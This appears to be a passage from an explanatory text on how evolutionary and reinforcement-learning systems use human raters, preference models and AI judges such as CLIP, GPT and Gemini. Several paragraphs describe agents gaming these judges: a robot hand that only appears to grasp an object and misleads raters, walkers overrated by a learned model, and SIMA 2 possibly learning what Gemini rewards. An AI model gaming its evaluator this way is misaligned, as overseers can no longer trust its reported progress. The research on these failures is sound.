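A computed score is enough when the designer would accept any agent that scores highly, however it does so. This is plausible for crossing a room, swimming fast or reaching a light, provided the simulation is sound and the tests cover the conditions that matter. It was not enough in *Panini*, which scored robot bodies by how far they moved under a fixed rhythm. That score was fast to compute, consistent and open to inspection, but it was only weakly related to the researchers' real concern, how well the bodies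 would move with a trained controller.

A designer can often fix a fitness function after looking at a few of the agents it scores highly, as a NERO player does by moving a slider. This takes far less human effort than judging every agent, but it works only if the designer can express what is wrong as something a program can measure, which Felt and Koonce failed to do for flocking.

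## Why train a model to predict the judge

Fitness functions are hard to write, and human judges are slow. A compromise is to have the judges assess a limited number of agents and train a program, called a preference model, to predict their judgements. The model then scores most of the agents, and evolution uses its scores in place of a fitness function. The designer doesn't have to state the rule that the judges follow, but she does have to go back to them when the model's predictions are uncertain, or when the agents have changed so much that the old judgements no longer apply.

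### The loop, step by step

*Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models* (Hornby and Bongard, 2012) describes a system of this kind called The Approximate User. It first shows the user a screen of up to 15 random designs. She selects the ones she likes, and the program records that she prefers each of these to each one she passed over. It then trains three small neural networks to reproduce the recorded preferences. An evolutionary algorithm breeds a population of five times as many designs as the screen holds for 25 generations, using the networks as the judge. The program shows the user some of the resulting designs, which should be good and varied, and the loop repeats until she is satisfied. With 15 designs on the screen, the networks judge about 1,900 designs for every screen she looks at.

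The program gets extra training data by assuming that preferences are transitive. If the user prefers A to B and B to C, it infers that she prefers A to C. In one example, five recorded preferences imply another four. The extra data is wrong if her taste changes between screens.

Someone also has to decide which agents the rater sees. Showing her the best ones lets her follow the progress of the run, but the model may learn more from agents it is unsure about. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, measured this uncertainty by training three models on different random samples of the same comparisons. If the models predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that a rater will prefer one walker to another, they disagree because they have too little data, so her answer would be useful. If all three predict 50%, the walkers may be equally good.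 The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people the ones on which the models disagreed most. This was a crude measure, and on some tasks random pairs worked better.

### From comparisons to scores

A rater who compares two agents gives neither of them a score, but the algorithm needs scores for selection. The usual way to get them is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that each agent has a hidden score s, and that the chance of a rater preferring agent a to agent b depends only on the difference between their scores:

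P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(b) − s(a))).

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose a half-trained model scores two of the nine invented walkers from the first section, giving 0.4 to A, which walks with even steps, and 1.2 to F, which somersaults. It puts the chance that a rater will prefer A at 1 / (1 + exp(0.8)), or 31%. The rater prefers A. The model's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to her answer, −ln 0.31 = 1.17. If she had preferred F, the penalty would have been only 0.37.

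Training follows the slope of the penalty to reduce it, raising A's score and lowering F's in proportion to how surprising the answer was, which is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. If each score moves by half that amount, A rises to about 0.75 and F falls to about 0.86. The predicted chance of a preference for A rises from 31% to 47%, and another answer like this one would put A ahead.

The program does this for all the comparisons together, choosing the scores that make the raters' actual answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. It works even when raters disagree. If three raters out of four prefer A to F, the best fit gives A a lead of ln 3, or 1.1 points, which corresponds to a 75% chance. But if every rater prefers A, a bigger lead always fits better, so the program needs a way to stop the scores from growing without limit. Christiano and colleagues penalised large values in the network.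 They also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is easy. This assumption keeps every predicted chance between 5% and 95%.

So far each walker has had its own score, which doesn't help with a walker that nobody has seen. A preference model instead calculates the score from measurements of the agent's behaviour, such as how long its body is upside down. When training lowers F's score, it changes how the model treats these measurements, so the scores of other somersaulting walkers fall too. One comparison can therefore affect the scores of thousands of agents. However, the model can't learn to penalise a dragging foot if none of its inputs reveals what the feet are doing.

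### How much human effort it saves in evolution

The simplest way to extend one judgement to a whole population requires no training. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues call it fitness interpolation in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*. The rater sees nine members of a population of 100 and picks the best. The software then scores every other member by how closely its genome resembles the winner's. They tested this with a program in place of the human rater, on strings of 100 ones and zeros where the goal was to get as many ones as possible. Each string's score was 100 minus the number of positions at which it differed from the winner.

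A conventional run, in which the simulated rater judged all ten members of a population for 20 generations, took 200 judgements. Fitness interpolation did about as well with 20 picks, reaching an average of 70 ones. But each pick required looking at nine strings, so the rater still looked at 180 strings instead of 200. At ten seconds each, watching that many walkers would take a person 30 minutes instead of about 33. The algorithm did better when it ran for ten generations between picks, averaging 76 to 79 ones depending on how it chose the nine strings.

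Scoring agents by their resemblance to the rater's last pick can rank a better agent below a worse one. Suppose the goal is a string of 100 ones and the rater picks a string with 60. A perfect string differs from her pick in 40 places and scores 60, while a near-copy with 59 ones scores 99. The population therefore converges on her last pick and improves only because her next pick is usually a little better. A trained model can, in principle, score a new agent higher than any the rater has seen.

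Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, tried to predict users' scores for designs of a vibrating part in a micromachine. They tested four kinds of classifier (programs that learn from examples to sort things into categories) and a fuzzy system (a set of if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true). The fuzzy system had only four simple rules, but it predicted the user's score 77% of the time on average, which they equated with a 51% reduction in human effort. The classifiers did well in validation tests but were less accurate than the fuzzy system on the data from user tests, because people scored the designs so differently. The rules that produced the saving are more like a written fitness function than a trained preference model.

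Hornby and Bongard compared two kinds of trained model. A comparator predicts which of two designs the user will prefer, and a fitness predictor predicts the score of a single design. To get scores to train on, the program sorts the designs into layers. It forms the top layer from the designs that no other design has beaten, removes them, and repeats the process with the rest. The task was to breed a square out of four connected lines, or a triangle out of three. A program simulated the user, which allowed 250 runs of each method. The table gives results with 15 drawings on the screen. A round is one screen of drawings, and the average number of rounds includes only successful runs.

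| Goal | No model | Fitness predictor | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 95% of a perfect score | 44% of runs, 63 rounds | 70%, 43 rounds | 96%, 23 rounds |
| Square, 99% | 3%, 69 rounds | 46%, 46 rounds | 84%, 25 rounds |
| Triangle, 95% | 100%, 19 rounds | 100%, 7 rounds | 100%, 6 rounds |
| Triangle, 99% | 70%, 57 rounds | 99.6%, 13 rounds | 100%, 9 rounds |

For a square at the 95% level, the comparator reduced the number of rounds by 63%, and many more runs succeeded. Real users might save fewer rounds, since the simulated user never tired or changed its criteria. The models also received the angles and relative line lengths, which are most of what defines a square. A model of graceful walking would have to learn what matters from measurements much less directly related to grace.

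*Rapid Human-Computer Interactive Conceptual Design of Mobile and Manipulative Robot Systems* (Hornby and Bongard, 2015) also describes this approach, in an experiment where a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target behind a wall. The fitness function rewarded getting close to the target, so robots that walked straight up to the wall did well and evolution often got stuck there. The algorithm multiplied this fitness by a preference model's score between 0 and 1. Simulated raters supplied one comparison a minute for half an hour and always preferred the robot that had gone further to the right by the middle of its trial. The program needed at most six comparisons to place a new robot among 16 ranked ones, because it narrowed down the robot's position instead of comparing it with every other robot.

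With one rater, 53 of 300 runs produced a robot that got round the wall. With two raters who agreed, 86 of 300 did, but each run used twice as many judgements. If the two raters had worked on separate runs, at least one run would have succeeded about 32% of the time, compared with 29% for the joint runs, but two runs need twice the computing. When one rater preferred the right side and the other the left, only 25 of 300 runs succeeded. The experiment did not measure how much the model reduced the number of ratings needed.

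In a month-long live-stream experiment by Mahoor and colleagues, 550 viewers sent 17,229 reactions to the robots. The researchers then trained preference models, which they called critics, for eight of the ten robot bodies. Each critic received the robot's joint movement and head position at 100 moments and predicted whether viewers had approved. For seven of the eight bodies, the critic's error was lower than when the researchers randomly shuffled the responses. The errors were still fairly high, but each critic had only 200 training examples, and the researchers thought more data might reduce the errors. They did not use the critics for selection, so the experiment did not test whether critics reduce the number of human ratings needed.

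### Larger tests in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has provided much larger tests. It usually improves a single controller, rather than breeding a population, by making actions followed by high reward more likely. Reward takes the place of fitness, and a preference model can supply it. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried this on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each task already had a programmed reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to check the results.

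Most of the raters were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They compared clips lasting one or two seconds and took three to five seconds over each pair. The model gave a reward to every moment in a clip and added up these rewards to score the clip. With 700 comparisons, the robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Human answers were usually only slightly less useful than those of a simulated rater that always answered according to the true reward. With 1,400 simulated answers, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the model had learned to reward the behaviour that leads up to success.

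The games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents improved at most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert, where short clips can be confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent beat one trained on the game's score by a standard method. Each task had only one run with human raters, so some of the differences between tasks may be luck.

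Christiano and colleagues also trained a one-legged robot to do back-flips, for which they had no reward function. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a researcher's time. Overall, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' experience. For the Atari games, the researchers estimated that the computing cost about $25 and that five hours of rating would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already comparable, they saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of ratings further.

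*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) needed far more judgements for a more open-ended task, in which agents followed spoken-style instructions and answered questions in a simulated house. The agents first learned by imitating people. Comparing two of their five-minute episodes was awkward because each had its own rooms, requests and conversation, so raters watched one recording at a time and marked the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. The researchers then trained a model to score moments in an episode, using the Bradley-Terry formula to compare an earlier moment with a later one. If a rater had marked progress in between, the model learned to give the later moment a higher score. The agent's reward at each step was the change in that score.

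Raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, about 30,000 hours of recordings. In live tests, people judged the trained agent successful in 89% of interactions, which is 93% of the rate humans achieved in the same role. The agent did better than one trained by imitation alone.

The team also trained agents on computed rewards for six scripted tasks, such as putting one object next to another. These agents did well on the scripted tasks but poorly when people judged how they handled requests from real users. This supports using human judgement for open-ended requests. However, the scripted tasks covered a much narrower range of behaviour, so the agents may have done poorly because of this narrow practice rather than the computed rewards.

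### Learning what counts as different

A preference model can also help evolution keep a varied population. Quality-diversity algorithms sort agents into cells by behaviour and keep the best agent in each cell. For a robot arm, a cell might be a small area that the hand can reach. Somebody normally has to choose the measurements that define the cells, which can be as hard as writing a fitness function when the difference that matters is style.

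Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn these measurements from judgements of similarity. A rater sees three solutions and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. The program describes each solution by a few numbers and tries to place similar ones close together. Its penalty for a wrong placement is

max(0, m + D(1,2) − D(1,3)),

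where D is the distance between two solutions, m is a fixed margin, and the rater has said that 2 is more like 1 than 3 is. If the margin is 1 and the distances are 2 and 2.5, the penalty is 0.5. It falls to zero once the third solution is a full unit further away than the second.

The program still needs a fitness function to find the best solution in each cell. For the robot arm, this function rewarded keeping the joint angles similar. Ding and colleagues report that, on benchmarks with a robot arm and a robot in a maze, the learned measurements worked about as well as hand-made ones and better than measurements discovered without human feedback. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) tests a similar method on another set of benchmark tasks and also finds that human feedback produces variety closer to what people want. Neither result shows that a model can replace a person's judgement of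 quality, because a program still computed quality in both studies.

### When the agents outgrow the model

The main weakness of a preference model is that it learns from agents that raters have seen, while selection keeps producing new ones. In the first generation, for example, most walkers might topple, tremble or shuffle, and the few that move while staying upright might also be the ones that take steps. A model trained on that generation would learn to reward staying upright and moving. Fifty generations later, a walker that slides across the floor by vibrating its feet would get a high score because it stays upright and moves fast, although no rater has approved of anything like it.

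Selection also picks walkers that the model overrates more often than chance would. Suppose 1,000 walkers are equally good and the model's random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The walker with the highest score will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average. It then becomes a parent, and if the model overrated it because of something in its gait, its children are likely to inherit that gait and be overrated too.

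The usual reply is to collect fresh ratings during the run. Christiano and colleagues tested this by comparing their normal method, which spreads comparisons over the run, with a version that gathers them all at the start. Both used simulated raters and the same number of comparisons. Agents trained only on early comparisons did poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. This is good evidence that the timing of the ratings matters, because neither rater error nor a shortage of comparisons can explain the difference. The experiment used reinforcement learning, though, so the effect may be a different size in an evolving population.

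The Interactive Agents Team also came to the view that a model's judgements are useful only for behaviour close to what raters have already seen. It tested a second round of ratings on requests to build a tower. The first model learned from 55,000 episodes with the imitation-trained agent. The researchers then recorded 66,000 episodes with the improved agent, had people rate them, and trained a new model on both sets. The agent trained with the new model was better than the previous one and scored higher than human players on this task. But the new model had more than twice as much data, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from using newer ratings.

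Needing fresh ratings makes a preference model less convenient, because the designer can't collect all the judgements in advance and leave the computer to run unattended. Christiano and colleagues reduced the burden by asking questions most often at the start and halving the rate each time the run doubled in length. Retraining also takes computing time. In the experiment with the walled-off target, runs with two agreeing raters and their extra models completed about 260 generations in half an hour, compared with about 310 for runs with one rater.

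New ratings also don't help when the behaviour misleads the raters too, as a simulated robot hand can if it only appears to hold an object. Raters may also judge each moment correctly and still teach the agent the wrong behaviour. The Interactive Agents Team warns that an agent may avoid an action that raters have often marked as a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. An evolving population could lose intermediate behaviours that lead to better ones in the same way. For example, a model trained on ratings from people who simply prefer robots that walk would give a low score to the waving leg that Gruau and Quatramaran's breeder rewarded.

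## Why let an AI model judge

A preference model is useful only after raters have judged hundreds or thousands of agents. A general language or vision model may not need those judgements, because it has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing and pictures. A designer can use such a model as an AI judge by describing in words the behaviour she wants, and it can start rating agents at once.

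In *OMNI* (2023), Zhang, Lehman and colleagues argue that an AI model can judge because people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, and a model trained on that writing should have learned the difference. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), which describes a successor to their system, adds that evaluating a solution is often easier than producing a good one, for models as well as people.

### From behaviour to a score

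A program first has to turn the agent's behaviour into something the model accepts, such as a picture, a video or text. For pictures, researchers often use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions from the internet. CLIP turns an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers of the same length. Training brings the lists closer together when the sentence fits the image. To score a picture against a description, a program computes the inner product of their lists by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results.

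Suppose a designer types "a figure walking with even steps", and CLIP turns the phrase into (0.6, 0.8, 0), though real lists have hundreds of numbers. A frame of the even-gaited walker A from the first section becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a frame of the somersaulting walker F becomes (0, 0.6, 0.8). A scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and F scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The algorithm can use these scores for selection as it would any others. But a single frame doesn't show movement, so walker H, which walks evenly in a circle, could score as well as A.

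A language model needs text, so the program can write a log of who moved where and who said what, then put it in a prompt with a criterion and the form the answer should take, such as a number or the word "pass". *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in this way to rate entire logs of simulated stories on 20 measures. The log has to contain the relevant information. If it records only a walker's position, no model can detect a limp. Some newer models accept video, so the prompt can include a recording of the simulation.

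### Searching for artificial life with CLIP

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP to search simulations of lifelike behaviour. Its system, ASAL, judges a whole simulated world instead of a single agent. The genome holds the rules of the world, such as how strongly different particles attract each other, or the neural network that steers every member of a flock. The program runs the world, draws it and gives the picture to CLIP.

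The researcher can type a description, such as "a caterpillar", and search for a world whose final picture matches it. For each description, an evolutionary algorithm tested 16 worlds per generation for 10,000 generations. Judging those 160,000 pictures at one second each would take a person 44 hours. The researcher can also describe several moments in order. Given "one cell" and then "two cells", a search that used gradient descent instead of evolution found rules that make a cell copy itself.

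ASAL can also look for worlds that keep changing, without any description. If v(T) is the list of numbers for the picture at time T, the score is the average over the run of

max over T′ < T of v(T) · v(T′),

which is the similarity between each picture and the earlier one most like it. A low score means that the world keeps producing pictures unlike its past. Kumar and colleagues calculated this for all 262,144 rules in a family of grid worlds. Conway's Game of Life, which people have long admired for the complex patterns its simple rules produce, came in the top 5%.

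To find a varied collection of worlds, Kumar and colleagues used a genetic algorithm with a population of 8,192. In each round it added 32 mutated worlds, then removed the 32 that looked most like their nearest neighbours. After 100,000 rounds it had tested 3.2 million new worlds, far too many for a person to compare. The collection of simulated flocks included flocking, circling and snaking. Felt and Koonce had struggled to find a formula that produced flocking, but Kumar and colleagues didn't need one. The algorithm kept worlds that looked different from one another, and people, rather than CLIP, then recognised flocking among them.

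Kumar and colleagues repeated the search with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, and with a simple comparison of pixels in place of CLIP, then judged the results by eye. CLIP's collection seemed slightly better to them than DINOv2's, and both seemed clearly better than the pixel-based one. They describe CLIP's measurements as aligned with human judgement, but they did not ask independent raters, so this claim rests largely on their own impressions.

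*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends ASAL by letting a model choose the targets as well. Gemma 3, which accepts text and images, proposes a target. ASAL then searches for a world that matches it, and the cycle repeats. A person no longer has to decide what to look for or whether the search has found it.

### Quality and interest

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) compares an AI judge with people, but it evolves creative writing instead of agents. A language model's quality score serves as the fitness of each text, and the algorithm keeps high-scoring texts of different kinds. People rated a sample of the texts it kept, and those with higher AI scores tended to get higher human ratings. The researchers also added up the average human rating in each category that people found in a set of texts. This total stays low if readers find little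 variety in a set, even when the AI judge rates it as varied.

The study tested the AI judge on texts that its own scores had already selected, where its mistakes matter most. But a correlation across a wide range of scores doesn't show that the judge can tell which of two good texts is better. The result is also weak evidence of how well an AI model can judge a gait from a video.

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, and their AI judge helped choose which tasks the agent should practise, rather than rating its behaviour. The judge receives a list of the tasks that the agent already does well and decides which others people would find interesting to learn next. A program measures how fast the agent's success rate is changing on each task and gives more weight to tasks where it is changing quickly. It then multiplies the weight of every task the judge calls boring by 0.001, so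 the agent practises an interesting task 1,000 times as often as a boring one with equal progress.

They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 impossible ones. The boring tasks repeated an interesting one with a number attached, such as collecting seven pieces of wood. An agent that practised tasks at random learned 4 of them. One guided by learning progress alone learned 55, including 9 interesting ones. With the language model GPT-3 as judge, the agent learned 82, including 14 interesting ones. (These are medians over ten runs.)

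To check GPT-3's choices, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with an oracle, a judge built to follow their own decisions about which tasks were interesting, and the agents did about equally well. The experiment shows that GPT-3 can recognise repetition, and further tests showed that it can also recognise the same task in other words. The experiment is weaker evidence that GPT-3 would agree with people about which of two new behaviours is more interesting. *OMNI-EPIC* uses its model for a judgement closer to this one. The model generates new tasks and judges whether each is novel, surprising or worthwhile compared with the most similar tasks in the system's archive.

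An AI judge might also recognise when an agent's existing skills are stepping stones to a new one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has never peeled an egg and so has earned no reward for it. If the agent already handles other delicate objects, a judge could infer that it only needs more practice. Zhang and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that language models can do this.

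### SIMA 2: programs, people and Gemini

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that plays three-dimensional video games with a keyboard and mouse, following instructions such as "Gather wood". The agent runs on a version of Gemini, Google's general AI model. It learns from recordings of human players and then by reinforcement learning, without evolution. The project uses all three kinds of judge.

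Programs score the tasks whose results they can detect. In research simulations and a benchmark based on Minecraft, they read the simulation's data, for example to check whether the agent has lifted a cube. Most commercial games don't expose such data, so the programs look for words on the screen, the colours of pixels or the agent's key presses. The team has made these checks stricter by requiring the words to stay on the screen for several seconds in some tasks, and by failing the agent in others if it does too much after completing the task.

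In six commercial games, people judge tasks that would be hard to judge with a program. They watch a video and decide whether the agent followed the instruction. Because raters don't always agree, the team collects five independent ratings of each video. The team considers human ratings more expensive than programs but suitable for more kinds of task. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the previous version, whether people or programs judged the tasks.

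Gemini takes over when the agent trains itself in a new game. One Gemini model looks at the current situation and sets a task that the agent can probably complete. Another receives a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, using a rubric that rewards completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on the scored attempts. The team wrote the rubric by adjusting the prompt until the scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of recordings. They needed only a small set of recordings because they used the human judgements to adjust the prompt instead of training a new model.

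The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not in the agent's training. At first the agent succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed list of tasks. After several rounds it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than experienced human players'. But Gemini provided both the training and test scores, so the agent may partly have learned to do what Gemini rewards. The rubric also penalises unnecessary actions, so a higher score than a person's doesn't necessarily mean the agent succeeded more often.

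The agent's progress in the game is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on Gemini's scoring of a video. After training on tasks that Gemini set and scored, the agent followed instructions from people and got much further through the game's sequence of tools and buildings than before. It built a shelter within an hour.

### A judge inside the simulation

A recording can't show how a character reacts to a broken promise if nobody breaks one. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, therefore put the judge into the simulation. Their simulation, at the game company KRAFTON, has a family of five, and people wrote 32 criteria for the family's behaviour. One is that a character asked for a coffee should fetch it or give a reason for refusing, not just say yes.

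For each criterion, a language model picks a family member to play, preferably one who could naturally bring about the situation it needs. To test how an adult handles a dangerous request, it might play a child. It can read about the other characters' relationships, memories and recent conversations, but it can talk and act only in the ways they can. It plans a situation, creates it, and observes the reply and what the character being tested does next. It then passes or fails that character, or tries again if there isn't enough evidence.

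The judge might give away the answer while setting up the test. If it warns the family that a knife is dangerous, it has supplied the response it was meant to look for. Another call to the model therefore checks each planned move and rejects any that would lead the character to the answer. The judge could instead tell an adult that a child is reaching for the knife.

Ryu and colleagues compared this judge with two that worked from recordings of ordinary sessions. One read the whole recording at once, and the other could search it. All three used the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the same rules for reaching a verdict. The table gives results for three kinds of character, from random to fairly sophisticated, with three runs of each.

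| Judge | Reached a verdict | Agreed with human labels | Found human-labelled passes | Found human-labelled failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the log | 56% | 33% | 64% | 8% |
| Searches the log | 54% | 40% | 51% | 32% |
| Enters the simulation | 92% | 70% | 82% | 60% |

The judge inside the simulation did better than the judge that searched the log mostly because it more often had evidence to judge. When they reached a verdict, both were right at least two-thirds of the time, by a rough calculation from these figures. The difference was largest for conflict and broken rules, where the judge inside the simulation agreed with people 96% of the time and the other two judges did so 17% of the time. On memory, it agreed with people only 33% of the time, because the evidence was spread over a long history.

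The judge also reported behaviour that its criteria didn't cover, such as a character repeating the same question after every action. Designers used these notes to write new criteria. Testing all 32 criteria in parallel took the judge about 21 minutes, compared with about an hour for a designer. That is still much slower than CLIP, which can score a picture almost instantly, because the judge has to act out each situation.

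Agreement of 70% may be good enough for finding problems in a game but could be poor for selection. Suppose 10 characters in a population of 100 meet a criterion. At the rates in the table, the judge would correctly pass about 8 of them and would not identify about 36 of the other 90 as failures. Some of those 36 would get a verdict of insufficient evidence, but if they all passed, more than four-fifths of the parents would be failures.

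### Which errors need human ratings

An AI judge's taste comes from its training data. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge inherits the biases of its language model, but they didn't measure those biases. All three judges used the same model and rules, which made the comparison fairer but meant that a shared bias wouldn't appear as a difference between them.

ASAL may have a similar problem. Many of the new forms it found in Lenia, a family of worlds with soft, creature-like patterns, resemble microscope images of cells and bacteria. CLIP may have found the most varied forms available, or it may be better at distinguishing things that resemble pictures on the internet. For judgements of what people find graceful or interesting, only human ratings can reveal such a bias. The raters also need to come from the intended audience, since a judge could match the average internet user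 and still misjudge what players of a particular game enjoy.

People aren't always needed to catch physical details that a model judge misses. A judge that sees only video may not notice that a foot slides or that a hand stops just short of an object. The SIMA Team list reliable visual understanding of complex three-dimensional scenes among the field's unsolved problems. This evidence is indirect because they are discussing their agent, but their judge comes from the same family of models. If the simulation exposes its data, a program can check whether the hand touched the object, probably more reliably than a person watching the same video. Human ratings are necessary when the game hides this information or when the detail matters because of how it looks, as with a slightly stiff walk.

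Errors that the judge and the agent share are harder to detect. SIMA 2's agent, task setter and judge all rely on Gemini. If the agent mistakes a pile of stones for a campfire and the judge makes the same mistake, the agent gets a high score and learns to repeat it, and its rising scores look like progress. A program can catch the error if it can read what the object is, but otherwise people have to watch the agent.

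Using different models for the agent and the judge should help. Ryu and colleagues used Gemma 4 to control the characters that used a language model, and GPT-5.4-mini to judge them. But different models can make the same mistakes. Kumar and colleagues were encouraged that the choice of vision model made little difference, and they mention a hypothesis that large models are converging on similar representations of the world. If the hypothesis is true, a second model is a weaker check on the first. The problem is smaller for a walker with an evolved neural network, because the network shares no training data with its judge.

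Zhang and colleagues expect any model to show faults once a system optimises for its approval. They propose asking people to evaluate the judge's output as often as necessary and training the judge further on their answers. In evolution, people should rate some agents that the judge has recently selected, because those are the ones it is most likely to have overrated. By checking 100 of these agents at random, people could estimate the share of good choices to within about ten percentage points. At ten seconds per agent, that would take one person about 17 minutes.

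## Fatigue, volunteers and paid raters

One person can check 100 agents in 17 minutes, but a whole evolutionary run may need tens of thousands of judgements, supplied one generation at a time. A designer can get these judgements from one patient user, from volunteers or from paid strangers.

### One user at a screen

*Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to Minimize User Fatigue in IEC*, by Pallez, Collard and colleagues, describes a typical single-user system as having a population of about 20 and running for about 20 generations. About 20 pictures fit on a screen at once. A full run takes about 400 judgements, or seven minutes at one second per picture. If the user has to watch each walker for ten seconds, the run takes 67 minutes, and few people want to spend that long watching walkers that mostly fall over in the early generations.

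When agents move, a rater's memory limits how many can be compared more than screen space does, because comparing each agent with those already seen is tiring and slow, as Takagi explains. Designers therefore keep the population small, but this gives evolution less variation to work with, so it tends to progress more slowly.

Takagi thought the limit of 10 or 20 generations was less damaging than it sounds, because evolutionary algorithms often improve fastest at the beginning and the user will accept anything she can't distinguish from the best solution. This is reasonable for a face or a colour scheme, but less reassuring for a walker that starts from random movements. Gruau and Quatramaran needed about 30 generations to evolve a single leg, with two experts who knew what to look for.

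Researchers have worked on the problem of fatigue ever since. Pei and Takagi report that most papers on interactive evolution describe applications, and that almost all the others are about making the method less tiring.

### Making the judging easier

The simplest remedy for fatigue in Takagi's survey is a coarser scale. A user scoring out of 100 may have to choose between 62 and 63 points, a difference she can't perceive. When researchers replaced such scales with five or seven levels, users found the work significantly less tiring. In simulations, the lost precision slowed evolution noticeably only after tens or hundreds of generations, and by then a human user would have stopped.

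Other researchers worked on sounds, which share a problem with moving agents because the user can't take in 20 of them at once. They tested three changes to a system for improving distorted speech:

- Every candidate in a generation processed the same recording, and the next generation used a new one. Users preferred this to hearing one recording throughout, which was dull, and to hearing a different one for each candidate, which made comparison hard.
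- The screen marked the best candidate so far, and users could replay it whenever they liked.
- The next sound started automatically as soon as the user had marked the last one. This worked better than 20 buttons that let her play the sounds in any order.

All three changes should suit walkers, but this is a guess, since the tests used only speech. For example, every walker in a generation could cross the same terrain, with a new terrain for the next generation.

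Pairwise comparison can also make judging more pleasant without making it shorter. Quiroz and colleagues describe a study of hearing-aid fitting in which users compared two settings at a time in a knockout tournament. These users needed about as many generations as users of an ordinary system, but said comparing was easier.

Several methods for reducing users' fatigue did well in computer tests but showed no significant benefit with people. One fits a smooth curve to the scores so far and adds the curve's best point to the population. It sped up evolution on seven mathematical test problems but did not significantly reduce users' fatigue on a face-drawing task. Another arranged candidates on the screen by predicted score, so that users only had to compare neighbours. Its predictions were good in simulation, but it did not significantly reduce fatigue either. These results are a reason for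 caution about Quiroz's method and Hornby and Bongard's preference models, which their inventors tested with simulated users.

Users can also save time by steering how candidates vary, which goes beyond judging them. In a system for building a picture of a suspect's face, users could freeze a feature they liked, such as the eyes, while the rest kept evolving. Each step took 30% longer, but the whole search was faster and the final face was significantly closer to the target. Another system drew a two-dimensional map of the candidates and their scores, and a person pointed to where the best solution seemed to lie. On test problems, a population of 20 with this help did as well as one of 100 to 1,000 without it.

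In *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation*, Suga, Ogata and Sugano (2008) asked robot users to judge only a few representative genomes and had a program estimate scores for the others, so the population could grow without extra work for the user. They also found that users' preferences changed easily during the interaction, which makes the estimates harder to trust as a session goes on.

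Pallez and colleagues proposed removing the marks altogether. An eye-tracker would record how long the user looked at each candidate (d), how often her eyes moved to it (t) and the average size of her pupils while she did so (p). The candidate's score would be

αd + βt + γp,

where the designer has to find suitable values for α, β and γ by experiment. They expected this at least to double the number of generations a user could manage. But eye-trackers were expensive, so they asked people to move a mouse to wherever they were looking, which they admit is tedious, and they gave no measurements of the time saved. Their method also assumes that people look longest at what they like. With the nine invented walkers, the somersaults might well hold a user's attention longer than a good, even walk.

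### Nine months on Twitch

Volunteers can share the work that exhausts a single user. The largest such trial with simulated robots is Twitch Plays Robotics, which Bongard's group streamed on the video site Twitch. The run that Matthews and Bongard describe lasted from 29 May 2019 to 13 March 2020. Its algorithm bred both the robots' bodies and their controllers without a fitness function.

There were ten robots at any time, each in its own colour. Every 30 seconds, the program picked two at random, gave both the same command and showed them side by side. Viewers typed the first letter of the colour of the robot that had obeyed better. The program counted each answer as an approval for that robot and a disapproval for the other. Both robots then sat out at least three showings, so that answers delayed by the video stream would still count for the right pair.

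The program counted each robot's approvals and disapprovals, and deleted a robot as soon as another had both more approvals and fewer disapprovals. A robot with 6 approvals and 2 disapprovals would eliminate one with 3 and 5, but not one with 3 and 1. The replacement was equally likely to be a mutated copy of the winner or a completely random robot. Matthews and Bongard chose this rule because it is a simple way to keep the population varied.

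Because the rule compares totals instead of proportions, the robots that the crowd had tested most and liked best had little power to remove bad newcomers. A robot with 40 approvals and 10 disapprovals can't eliminate a newcomer that has lost its only comparison, since the newcomer has fewer disapprovals. Only a robot with no disapprovals can do that, and such a robot will usually have been judged few times.

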